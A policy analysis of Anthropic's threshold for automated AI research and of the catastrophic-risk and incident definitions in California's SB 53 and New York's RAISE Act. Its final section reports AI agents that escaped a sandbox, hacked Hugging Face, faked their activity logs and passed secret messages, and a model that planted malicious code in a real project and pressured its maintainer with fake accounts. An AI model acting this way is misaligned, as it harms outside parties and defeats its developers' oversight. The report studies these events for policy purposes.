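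Anthropic excludes the last two situations because the threshold is meant to capture "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement". If AI is only offsetting a slowdown, the trend may simply continue. That is a fair reading of the threshold's purpose, but it assumes the slowdown will last. If a chip shortage caused the slowdown and then ended, the underlying yearly gain could rise from threefold back to ninefold. With AI still doubling the rate, the total yearly gain would jump from 9-fold to 81-fold, and Anthropic would have had little warning unless it had foreseen the recovery.

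The exclusion also omits a danger that does not depend on speed. In the constant case, AI is responsible for half of all progress, and humans may understand less and less about how the company builds its models. The separate threshold for misaligned AI covers some of that danger. A model that could replace the whole research staff would also still cross the automated research threshold through substitution, at any pace of progress.

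### What follows when a model crosses

Anthropic calls a model "highly capable" once it concludes that the model has crossed this threshold. A Risk Report on such a model must undergo outside review if it is "significantly redacted", meaning that readers of the public version could not meaningfully judge whether they agree with its conclusions. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board or the oversight trust can each decide that a report is significantly redacted. At least one reviewer then receives a copy from which Anthropic has removed only what the law or its legal rights require, and Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days. If the redactions are minor, outside review is required only when the oversight trust asks for it.

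The label also triggers Anthropic's two commitments to delay. The first applies when Anthropic has a clear lead, and the second when every relevant competitor can make a strong safety case. The first also covers a model that Anthropic is about to develop, and it ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Neither applies when a careless competitor is close behind, and a highly capable model may well first appear in that situation.

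Anthropic also plans to have other measures in place by then, including ambitious security projects and central logs of all critical AI development, which AI systems would search for problems. Anthropic's 2025 policy required protection against theft by governments at AI R&D-5, but the current one only recommends it to the industry. Mowshowitz noted that Anthropic still treats attacks by governments as outside the scope of its security. He also argued that the plans do little to prevent a concentration of power or a loss of control, the harms Anthropic gives as reasons for the threshold. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he had already described the rewritten policy as "a plan of action, not a set of commitments".

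### How close Anthropic's models are

In the August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic concluded that none of its models had crossed the threshold for automated AI research. Webull carried a news report of the main findings. Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code added to Anthropic's products and systems, and AI had made the company's research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. Anthropic was less confident of this than before, because models were reaching the maximum scores on its most concrete tests. It rated the risk from automated research as low. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company saw signs of acceleration but was not slowing development broadly.

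Anthropic's best evidence on whether a model could replace its research staff was CoBench, a test in which models diagnose the causes of problems that Anthropic's researchers had already solved. An unreleased model called Model 2 succeeded on 62.8 percent of them, compared with 54.8 percent for Mythos Preview. Anthropic thinks a score of 85 percent would indicate a model able to replace its research staff. The scores probably understate the share of all such problems that the models can solve, because Anthropic had removed the ones that Mythos Preview solved reliably.

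Anthropic again assessed acceleration using an index of benchmark scores. Mowshowitz reports that Mythos was several months ahead of the earlier trend, but that Anthropic did not believe AI had caused the jump. The graph implied that AI was not speeding up progress substantially, which he found hard to reconcile with the progress he saw. He considered whether progress is getting harder, which would resemble the edge case that Anthropic excluded in July, but he thought this explanation was a stretch. Anthropic does not appear to have announced since the August report that any model has crossed the threshold.

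### Better wording or a higher bar

The rewordings arguably improved the concept. The April version removed an ambiguity and added substitution, which could cover a model even if bottlenecks prevent it from doubling progress. The July version fits Anthropic's stated purpose more closely. On the published evidence, it did not change whether any model met the threshold, since the August models had not met even the comparison with research without AI. Mowshowitz, who objected strongly to the new weapons threshold in May, called this one "harder to parse but fine".

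A less noticed change, to the burden of proof, is more worrying. Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic had to treat a model as having crossed the threshold unless it could show otherwise. Since February, a model counts as highly capable only if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the threshold. Anthropic has since reported twice that its confidence in its findings was falling. Enough doubt would have triggered stronger safeguards under the old rule, but under the new one it can leave Anthropic's duties unchanged.

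Mowshowitz predicts that if a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, Anthropic or any other leading developer will change the threshold or find another way to ignore the result. He accepts that rules sometimes need loosening, but wants a much higher bar for changing them when a model is about to cross a threshold.

Internal records could help show whether that has happened here. Anthropic's changelog attributes the July revision to issues that came up "in discussion". The revision looks like ordinary maintenance if staff raised the constant-progress case as a hypothetical, but more like an attempt to avoid the consequences if they raised it after estimating that their own research fitted the pattern. Outside reviewers could also judge each new model under both the old and the new wording and publish any difference. A future revision that brought a current model over the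 threshold, despite the disadvantage to Anthropic, would be evidence of good faith.

Anthropic could make later changes easier to judge by stating its baseline. The policy gives the ninefold gain only as an example, while the 2025 version estimated 35-fold. The choice affects whether the threshold gives enough warning. According to the August report, as Mowshowitz quotes it, Anthropic most fears a gain of between 1,000-fold and 10-billion-fold within a year, and it regards a doubling of progress as a potential early warning. Doubling progress squares the gain, so the warning would come at 81-fold with a ninefold baseline, well before the danger, but at 1,225-fold with a 35-fold baseline, already within the range Anthropic fears.

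## California's "catastrophic risk" and its adoption in New York

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 29, 2025, defines "catastrophic risk" in law. New York adopted the same definition in 2026, and Illinois followed with a similar law. A company cannot rewrite California's definition as it can those in its own safety policy. Anthropic, for example, rewrote its policy's threshold for automated research three times in 2026.

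The statute, which appears in a database of AI laws as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets four conditions. A risk is catastrophic only if it meets all of them:

1. The risk is "foreseeable and material".
2. By building, storing, using or releasing a frontier model, the developer will "materially contribute" to the harm.
3. The harm either kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or costs over $1 billion in damaged or lost property.
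4. The harm arises from a single incident in which the model does at least one of three things. It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It acts "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" and carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. Or it evades the control of its developer or user.

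The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* and Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* wrongly list the harm figures and help with weapons as separate ways for a risk to qualify. On that reading, a model that gave expert help with a weapon would pose a catastrophic risk even if the weapon could hurt only one person. The blog post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* correctly states that the harm must reach one of the figures and come about in one of the three ways. The first two summaries also put the number of people at "50 or more", but the statute requires more than 50.

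The words "arising from a single incident" come right after the property clause, so a lawyer might argue that they limit only property damage and that deaths count even if they result from several incidents. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a legislative analysis from September of that year, applies the condition to both kinds of harm, which is the more natural reading.

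### How likely the harm must be, and how much the model must add

The statute defines twelve terms, including "property" and "model weight", but not "foreseeable", "material", "serious injury", "incident" or "cyberattack". It also sets no probability threshold. If a developer estimates that its model has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of helping someone kill 5,000 people, the expected toll is five deaths a year, which sounds material. Another developer could argue that a 99.9 percent chance of nothing happening makes the risk immaterial. The statute does not settle this disagreement. Each large developer makes the first judgment in writing its own thresholds for when a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk.

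The "materially contribute" standard is easier to meet than direct causation, which Anthropic's 2023 policy required. If a model gives instructions to a terrorist who then releases a toxin, the model could have materially contributed to the deaths even if only the terrorist directly caused them.

### Fifty people or a billion dollars

The total can combine the dead and the injured, so 20 deaths and 31 serious injuries appear to meet the threshold. It is less clear which injuries count as serious. If a chlorine release put 60 people in the hospital overnight and all of them recovered, a court might or might not find their injuries serious.

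"Property" includes intangible property, so stolen trade secrets or destroyed data could count if the parties could agree on their value. It is less clear whether lost income counts. A cyberattack that closed several ports for a week might cost businesses $5 billion in sales while damaging almost nothing. OpenAI's definition of severe harm would include those lost sales because it counts "economic damage". California's definition requires damage to or loss of property, and income from sales that never took place is arguably not property.

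A separate section excludes any loss in the value of equity, so if an attack took $20 billion off a company's market value, none of that would count toward the $1 billion threshold. The exclusion probably makes the threshold more useful, since share prices can fall that far on news of an incident that destroyed nothing. The statute does not adjust the threshold for inflation, so over time it will cover events that are smaller in real terms. At 3 percent inflation, the threshold would lose about a quarter of its real value in ten years.

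### What counts as a single incident

Suppose a model acting without supervision steals $10 million from each of 150 banks over a year. The total is $1.5 billion, but no single theft comes near the threshold. The same committee's earlier *SB 53* analysis (2025) describes a July 2025 draft that referred to a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", which would probably have covered this case. The legislature deleted "scheme" and "course of conduct".

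A court would probably treat the deletion as deliberate and count 150 incidents. The other side could cite a clause near the end of SB 53 that requires courts to interpret it liberally in light of its purposes. If the model had instead released a program that spread to all 150 banks in one night, most people would call that one incident. The same amount of theft can therefore meet the threshold or fall short of it, depending on how quickly it happens.

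### Cyberattacks that people direct

Suppose a criminal gang uses a model to write malicious software, then directs an attack on hospitals that kills 60 patients. The deaths exceed the threshold and the model contributed materially, but the attack falls outside California's definition because it involved no chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, people supervised every step, and the model never escaped control.

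The July draft would have included the gang's attack, because it covered a model's capacity to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack" with no condition about human oversight. The September amendments added that condition. The legislature's findings, at the start of the statute, still list "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking" among the dangers that could be catastrophic, which describes the gang's attack. A court can use findings to interpret unclear words, but the requirement that humans be absent is fairly clear.

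The committee based its choice of the three routes on advice from a working group that Newsom had appointed. The group advised legislators to focus on marginal risk, meaning danger beyond what earlier technologies such as search engines already pose. The committee argued that each route involved something that used to require an expert. For cyberattacks, it gave the example that a model can write the code for a virus and can find weaknesses by itself. Writing the code is just as new, and just as useful to a beginner, when a human supervises the attack, so this reasoning supports the July wording at least as well as the final wording. The final wording also fits awkwardly with the rule for weapons, where expert-level assistance to a human is enough.

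Cases with a little human involvement are harder to classify. If someone gives a model a target on Friday and returns on Monday to find the attack complete, it probably qualifies because nobody oversaw or supervised it. If the person checked in once a day and typed "continue", whether it qualifies depends on whether that involvement was "meaningful". Closer supervision by the attacker could therefore take an attack outside the definition, although the definition places duties on developers, not attackers.

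The weapons and control routes are also unclear in places. "Expert-level assistance" might exclude simple instructions for a crude chemical weapon, even one that could kill 60 people, because no expert would be needed to give them. The control route requires neither a crime nor an absence of supervision, and the statute doesn't define evasion. When a user tricks a model into ignoring its safeguards, the developer has in a sense lost control, but the better reading is that this doesn't count, because the user did the evading rather than the model.

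The list of crimes leaves out manslaughter, so if a model running a chemical plant made a careless mistake that killed 60 workers, the accident would probably fall outside the definition unless the model had also evaded control. The definition also excludes dangers that kill nobody and damage no property. The law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contrasts the statute's focus with more immediate concerns such as bias, misinformation and privacy.

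### What the definition excludes

The exclusion most likely to matter covers risks from information in a model's output that the public can already get elsewhere "in a substantially similar form". It would apply to a model that repeats a textbook's account of nerve agents, but probably not to one that combines steps from forty papers into a working plan, even if each step is public. The committee made a similar distinction when it wrote that a search engine might point to dangerous pathogens, while a frontier model can combine the information and guide someone through making a new one.

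California's exclusion for public information requires a source "other than a foundation model", so a developer can't defend itself by showing that a rival's model gives the same answer. Anthropic's 2023 definition would have allowed that defense. It is unclear whether a website counts as a separate source if a user posts a model's answer there. The exclusion also grows as dangerous information spreads, because California compares models with whatever is public at the time, whereas OpenAI compares its models with the tools of 2021.

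The definition also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, so a lawful military operation that used a frontier model would not count, however many people it killed. It does not exclude the activity of other governments, including California's. Another clause excludes harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. This clause adds little because the definition already requires a material contribution, but it may reassure developers whose models are small components of larger programs.

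SB 53's whistleblower protections contain a second, nearly identical definition of catastrophic risk, which refers to "foundation models", a broader category with no minimum computing power. A safety employee at a frontier developer can therefore report a danger from one of its smaller models, even though the framework the company must publish need not cover it. The employee must reasonably believe that the danger is "specific and substantial". Business groups told the committee that these terms were "inherently subjective" and asked for a clearer line.

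### From "critical harm" to "catastrophic risk"

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had proposed a much stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* analysis, an early version defined a "hazardous capability" as one that could enable certain harms in a way that would be "significantly more difficult" without the model. The harms were mass-casualty weapons, and at least $500 million of damage from attacks on critical infrastructure or from a model's own criminal conduct.

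In the final text, AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), the term became "critical harm". The bill kept the $500 million figure and adjusted it for inflation, but never defined "mass casualties". It covered cyberattacks on critical infrastructure for which a model gave "precise instructions", so the gang's attack on hospitals could have qualified. It also covered other grave harms of comparable severity. Such a general clause is vague, but it can cover a disaster that nobody foresaw. SB 53 has no such clause, so a new kind of catastrophe would have to fit one of its three routes.

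SB 1047 would have barred developers from releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable critical harm. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) defended this as a ban only for "extreme cases". Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might prove as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. In the veto message as the committee quotes it, he did not criticize the definition of critical harm or the $500 million figure.

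In 2025, SB 53 dropped the ban and focused on disclosure. The July draft set the threshold at harm to more than 100 people or more than $1 billion in damage. In September, legislators narrowed the bill to answer its opponents. Besides the changes to cyberattacks and single incidents, they removed a requirement for independent audits from 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, raised the revenue cutoff for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, and replaced "a serious or violent felony" with the shorter list of crimes. However, they broadened the definition of catastrophic risk by lowering the number of people harmed from more than 100 to more than 50.

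The committee's September analysis explains the three routes at some length but gives no reason for either figure. The change may have been a concession to the bill's supporters in return for the narrower wording elsewhere, but that is a guess. Lowering the threshold from 100 people to 50 also raised the property damage equivalent to one casualty from about $10 million to about $20 million. Nobody seems to have argued publicly for either rate.

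A reporting rule can reasonably have a low threshold, but that would justify many numbers besides 50. It also cannot explain why the figure changed between July and September, since the bill contained no ban at either stage. The difference between 50 and 100 deaths probably matters little for planning, because a developer worried about engineered diseases or escaped models will mostly be considering far larger events. The number matters more after an incident, when officials can count the victims.

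### The duties that follow

A large developer in California must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. When it releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must also send the state a summary of the risks from models it uses internally. Developers must report critical safety incidents, including harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, within 15 days. They must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks.

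None of this stops a developer from releasing a model that it believes poses a catastrophic risk. The July draft would have required the developer to explain why it was releasing the model, but the final law requires only the summaries. A developer can bind itself by promising in its framework not to release such a model, because breaking the framework can bring a penalty of up to $1 million. Making fewer firm promises lowers the risk of a penalty. The developer can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

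### Which developers the law covers

The scope threshold is based on training compute and revenue. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ (100 trillion trillion) computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A "large frontier developer" is a company that has trained or begun training such a model and, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

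Smaller frontier developers have lighter duties. They must publish basic facts about each model, such as its release date and intended uses, and must report incidents. The civil penalties apply only to large developers, so a smaller one that failed to report an incident would not face the $1 million penalty.

A startup with billions of dollars in investment and almost no sales would count as small under SB 53's revenue test, however dangerous its model. Business groups raised this problem, quoting the governor's working group, which had cautioned against thresholds based on the developer's size and had cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as a small firm with an influential model. Their point is fair, though several of the same groups had opposed the stricter SB 1047. Newsom's objection to SB 1047 also applies to SB 53, which he signed. SB 53 uses the same figure for computing power and adds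 the revenue test, so its main duties still fall on large companies. Its lighter duties cost those companies less but don't make smaller models any safer. The legislature conceded in its findings that smaller models might pose catastrophic risks in the future and might require another law.

### New York lowers the figure and drops the ban

New York's RAISE Act began closer to SB 1047. The version that both houses passed in 2025, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), defined "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of damage to rights in money or property. A model had to cause or materially enable the harm, either through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or through criminal conduct with no meaningful human intervention. A large developer could not deploy a model if doing so would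 create an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

That version set a strict standard for causation. If a person used the model to do harm, the harm counted against the developer only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in it, the person's conduct was a foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities, and a better design or better safeguards could have prevented or reduced the harm. In the case of the terrorist and the toxin, a developer could have argued that mass murder is a possible but not a probable consequence of releasing a chatbot.

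After last-minute negotiations, lawmakers replaced much of the RAISE Act's text with California's (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, 2026). The amending bill repealed the original article and adopted California's definition of "catastrophic risk", including its exclusions (New York State Senate, 2026). The bill became law on March 27, 2026 (LegiPlex, *New York 2025-2026 Regular Session*, 2026), and the amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

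| Text | People killed or seriously injured | Damage | Cyberattacks directed by people | Ban on release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, final text (2024, vetoed) | "Mass casualties", undefined | At least $500 million | Yes, if the model gives precise instructions for attacking critical infrastructure | Yes |
| SB 53, July 2025 draft | More than 100 | More than $1 billion | Yes | No |
| SB 53, enacted September 2025 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | No | No |
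| RAISE Act, 2025 version | 100 or more | At least $1 billion | No | Yes |
| RAISE Act, amended 2026 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | No | No |

The amended act covers more risks of mass death than the 2025 version did, but it requires much less of developers when those risks are severe. If a model poses a serious risk of helping someone kill 80 people with a chemical weapon, the developer's framework must now address that risk, which fell below the 2025 threshold. The 2025 version also prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of helping someone kill 80,000 people. The amended act allows the developer to publish a summary of its assessment and release that model anyway.

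The amendments raised the threshold in some respects. The amended definition requires a single incident, excludes lost equity and public information, and covers fewer crimes. However, it also adds models that evade control and drops the special test for harm that a human inflicts.

New York kept some duties stricter than California's. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe it has. Large developers must describe "in detail" how they handle each subject in their frameworks. They must also file a disclosure statement every two years identifying their owners and contacts, and they must help pay for the state office that administers the act. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million in the 2025 version.

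The act's scope also changed. New York had defined a large developer as one that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million on computing power for such models. It now uses California's revenue test, so a company that spends heavily but earns little escapes the main duties. The amended act also drops a 2025 provision that covered some smaller models made through distillation, which means using a large model or its output to train a smaller one.

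### Who can revise the definitions

By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the three definitions that determine which companies SB 53 covers: "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It can suggest new criteria as well as new numbers, but only the legislature can adopt them. An earlier draft of the bill would have let the Attorney General revise the definition of a large developer by regulation. The annual review does not include the definition of "catastrophic risk", so no one is required to regularly reassess its 50-person threshold, its single-incident requirement or its reference to an absence of human oversight.

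New York's arrangement is broader. From 2028, its new office in the Department of Financial Services must publish an annual report that includes any changes it recommends to the act, which could include changes to the definition of catastrophic risk. The office can also make rules to carry out the act and consider additional reporting requirements. It might use its rulemaking power to explain what "cyberattack" or "meaningful" oversight means, but changing the figure of 50 would presumably take a new law.

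### Similar figures in other bills

Illinois enacted the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act in July 2026. The act closely follows California's and New York's definitions and thresholds, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), but adds the independent audits that California dropped. The audit requirement begins on January 1, 2028, a year after the rest of the law, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

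At the signing, Governor JB Pritzker said that Congress and the president should be passing similar legislation but had "so far been unwilling", the Daily Herald reported. California and New York can each accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting standard if it is at least roughly as strict as the state's own. SB 53 also does not apply where federal law preempts it, so Congress could replace California's definition with a looser one.

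Another Illinois bill, the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (Senate Bill 3444), uses similar figures to protect developers from lawsuits. A developer would not be liable for "critical harms" that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly if it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report and had followed the protocol before release. Critical harm again means the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage, through weapons or through a model's unsupervised criminal conduct. *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* (Tolomia, 2026) cites a Wired report that OpenAI supported the bill. The bill went to a Senate committee in February 2026 and had not moved further by April (Illinois General Assembly, *Bill Status for SB 3444*, 2026).

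Lowering the casualty threshold gives developers more risks to assess under SB 53, but under SB 3444 it would protect them from more lawsuits. If a developer's carelessness led a model to seriously injure 99 people through its unsupervised conduct, the victims could sue under ordinary law, but with 100 injured, a developer that had met SB 3444's conditions would be immune. Supporters could argue that a single disaster of that size might bankrupt a company that had followed its published safety plan. But the bill would remove victims' negligence claims when there were the most victims to compensate, so someone who favors a low threshold in SB 53 to protect the public would have good reason to want a very high one in SB 3444.

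## The Hugging Face intrusion and California's definition of a reportable incident

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. California's SB 53 already required developers to report dangerous events to the state, but state officials concluded that it did not cover this one. The law requires a report only for a "critical safety incident", a term legislators had narrowed shortly before passing the bill.

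### The four kinds of incident

In its September 2025 analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk, as the statute defines it, materializes and causes harm.
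3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must occur "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk".

A developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must also alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

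The 24-hour rule applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents. Suppose a developer loses control of a model that is tampering with a city's water supply, and nobody has drunk the water yet. The danger is imminent, but the loss of control has not caused an injury, so the text does not clearly require the developer to alert anyone. The committee says a developer must alert the police if, for example, it discovers that its model helped develop a bioweapon. If nobody has used the weapon, that example doesn't seem to fit any of the four kinds of critical safety incident.

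### What the late amendments removed

The July 2025 draft of the bill had a wider definition, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection set out in an earlier analysis. Under the draft, unauthorized access to a model's weights was reportable even if it hurt nobody. Loss of control counted if it damaged "rights in money or property", with no minimum amount. Deception counted even if it did not show an increase in catastrophic risk.

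According to a CalMatters transcript, when Senator Scott Wiener presented an earlier version of the bill, he gave "a loss of model control" as an example of a critical safety incident and did not mention injuries. According to the committee, legislators had by September limited some kinds of incident to those that "actually result in harm".

The table applies both versions to the July 2026 events.

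| Kind of incident | July 2025 draft | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Access to model weights | Unclear: depends on whether the agents reached OpenAI's weights | No: no known injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | No: damage far too small | No: damage far too small |
| Loss of control | Probably yes: damage to Hugging Face's property | No: no known injury |
| Deception of the developer | Probably yes | Arguable |

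The intrusion had some features of a catastrophic risk as the statute defines it, since the models carried out a cyberattack without supervision and evaded their developer's control. But nothing suggests that the loss of some private data and code amounted to anywhere near $1 billion.

The change to the loss-of-control clause mattered most. The draft would probably have required a report of the intrusion, because copying a company's private data arguably damages its property rights. The enacted clause covers a runaway model that physically injures one person, but not one that runs commands on 41 of another company's servers.

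Even the phrase "loss of control" is open to argument. John Lindsay of OpenAI told a legislative hearing on August 10 that it had "technical and legal meanings" (CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2026). He said the company considered several factors, including whether a model was pursuing the objective it was given and whether humans could contain it. A developer could use the first factor to argue that a model told to do well on a hacking test had stayed under control while it hacked a third party. Lindsay said he could not yet classify the incident.

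### The deception clause

Deception is the only kind of reportable incident that does not require harm, and the only kind that the intrusion may qualify as. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reported that the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs. However, the clause applies only if the agents deceived the developer in order to subvert its controls or monitoring. METR concluded that the agents were mainly concerned with how the test was scored, so OpenAI could argue that they wanted to fool a scoring program and not the staff supervising them.

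The law's exclusion for certain evaluations probably doesn't exempt the intrusion. It applies only to the deception clause, and only to evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer, but OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* described the exclusion too broadly when it reported that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

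The hardest condition to apply is "materially increased catastrophic risk". It resembles Carnap's incremental sense of confirmation, in which evidence only has to raise a probability, but the statute specifies no baseline for the increase. Lindsay told legislators that the incident showed AI could now carry out attacks "completely autonomously", which suggests a greater risk than people had assumed. OpenAI could reply that the hacking showed this, not the faked logs. A regulator could reasonably have decided either way.

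### What the state said

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told the August hearing that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold". He did not address each of the four kinds of incident. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, then listed the thresholds as she understood them, including 50 people dead or injured and $1 billion in damage. Neither discussed deception, and METR had not yet published its study.

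Bauer-Kahan said the law left "gaping holes" in the information the state receives. She also said loss of control had to threaten death or serious injury to 50 people or $1 billion of damage. That confuses two parts of the statute, because a single bodily injury is enough under the loss-of-control clause. Her criticism still holds, because a serious cyberattack may injure nobody.

There is no public evidence that OpenAI filed a report under SB 53. When Bauer-Kahan asked whether the state's reporting portal had received any reports, Snow did not say yes or no. He said his office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the recent incidents had come to light through voluntary disclosure. OpenAI told Bloomberg it had been in contact with law enforcement and other authorities, according to KQED.

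Outsiders cannot check the portal because the statute's reporting section, reproduced by Counsel Stack, exempts incident reports from California's public records law. From January 2027, the office must give the legislature and the governor an annual summary of anonymized and combined information.

The office's view may not be final. Mission Local reported in September that Attorney General Rob Bonta, who enforces SB 53, had announced an investigation into the hack.

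Wiener became more critical of the law over the summer. In July he told KQED that it was strong but that the work wasn't finished. In September he told Mission Local that SB 1047, the stricter bill Newsom had vetoed, would have covered the incident. Newsom's spokesperson replied that the governor had signed SB 53, which "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs".

### The case for a narrow definition

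A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law was not meant to require a report each time an AI company has a cybersecurity incident. That limit is sensible because developers run huge numbers of tests, many of them meant to provoke bad behavior, and too many reports of models misbehaving as expected could make the few important ones hard to find. A broad duty to report might also discourage testing. Lindsay argued at the hearing that the lesson of the intrusion was "safer testing and stronger defense, not less testing".

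OpenAI also publicly disclosed its role the day after it connected the attack to its models. If SB 53 had applied and its 15-day reporting period had started then, on July 20, OpenAI would have had until August 4 to report to the state.

Voluntary disclosure depends on a company looking for incidents and choosing to publish them. Hugging Face had announced the breach before OpenAI commented publicly. Kyla Guru of Anthropic told the hearing that Anthropic searched 141,000 of its test logs only after OpenAI's disclosure, and found three cases in which its models had broken into real organizations. According to Mission Local, Reuters in September linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, which had not been public before.

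Anthropic's search also weakens the worry about a flood of reports. A rule that covered only break-ins at outside organizations would have required only three reports from those 141,000 logs. One of Anthropic's incidents involved a model below the frontier, and SB 53 encourages but does not require developers to report incidents with such models.

### The UK test of Claude Mythos 5

In another incident in July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, was testing the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and cyber safeguards off. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of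 dishonesty" in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

On these facts, the incident would not be reportable under SB 53. Nobody was hurt, which rules out the first three kinds of reportable incident. The model was plainly deceptive, but its target was the maintainer, and the fourth kind covers only deception of the developer. The wording about evaluations therefore does not affect the result.

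The exclusion for evaluations "designed to elicit" deception would matter if the model had also deceived Anthropic, for example by hiding its actions from the company's monitors. On a narrow reading, a hacking test is not designed to elicit deception of the developer, so the deception could count as a reportable incident. On a broad reading, an evaluator who turns off safeguards and gives a model internet access has invited misconduct in general, so the exclusion applies.

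The institute later replayed the scenario to study why the model had attacked. If the model had deceived Anthropic's monitors in both the original test and a replay designed to bring out that deception, only the deception in the original test could have been reportable, even if the model had done the same thing both times.

The exclusion makes sense when researchers try to make a model misbehave inside a simulation and succeed, but less sense when a test affects people who never agreed to take part. The maintainer of the software project faced the same malicious code regardless of what the testers meant to elicit.

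### Counting damage or counting warnings

Much of SB 53's definition depends on harm that has already occurred. This limits the number of reports and makes them easier to verify, since a hospital record can show that somebody was injured. It also makes reporting depend partly on luck. If the agents had broken into a hospital's systems instead of Hugging Face's and the intrusion had injured a patient, OpenAI would have had to report much the same behavior.

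A definition based on warning signs would give the state information earlier, but someone would have to judge which signs were serious. It could also discourage developers from looking for them, since those with the best monitoring would find and report the most incidents.

The purpose of the reports is a reason to count at least some warnings as reportable incidents. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that the system should help people identify and reduce potential harms "before escalating into catastrophes". A definition that usually requires an injury serves that aim poorly. In late May, OpenAI saw an agent pass messages and reach the internet without permission. A report due within 15 days would have reached the state by mid-June, about a month before the intrusion.

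The report might not have prevented anything, since the reporting section does not let the Office of Emergency Services order a developer to stop a test. But the office can pass reports to the governor, the legislature, state agencies and the federal government, and officials could have asked OpenAI what it was doing about the problem while there was time to fix it.

### Requests to change the law

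On August 3, Hugging Face's chief executive called for requiring AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. On August 21, OpenAI asked California to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for "potential serious incidents", which it defined as conduct that could bypass an outside party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. The proposal, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, also called for stronger protections to stop models from getting around a developer's internal security.

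Because of the word "could", the proposal would cover near misses. It would also apply to unreleased models. Nathan Calvin of Encode welcomed the request because the idea that a model can be dangerous before release is still new to policymakers. But the quoted passage describes a duty to monitor and does not mention a duty to report the findings. It is also limited to confidential information, so it might not cover a model that inserts malicious code into a public software project.

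California has taken several steps since then, though none appears to have changed the definition of a critical safety incident:

- In late August, the legislature passed a bill requiring the state to certify independent organizations that can test frontier models. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) gives January 2028 as the deadline for certification.
- In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to draft new safety rules, including the "kill switch" requirement he had vetoed in 2024, according to Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*.
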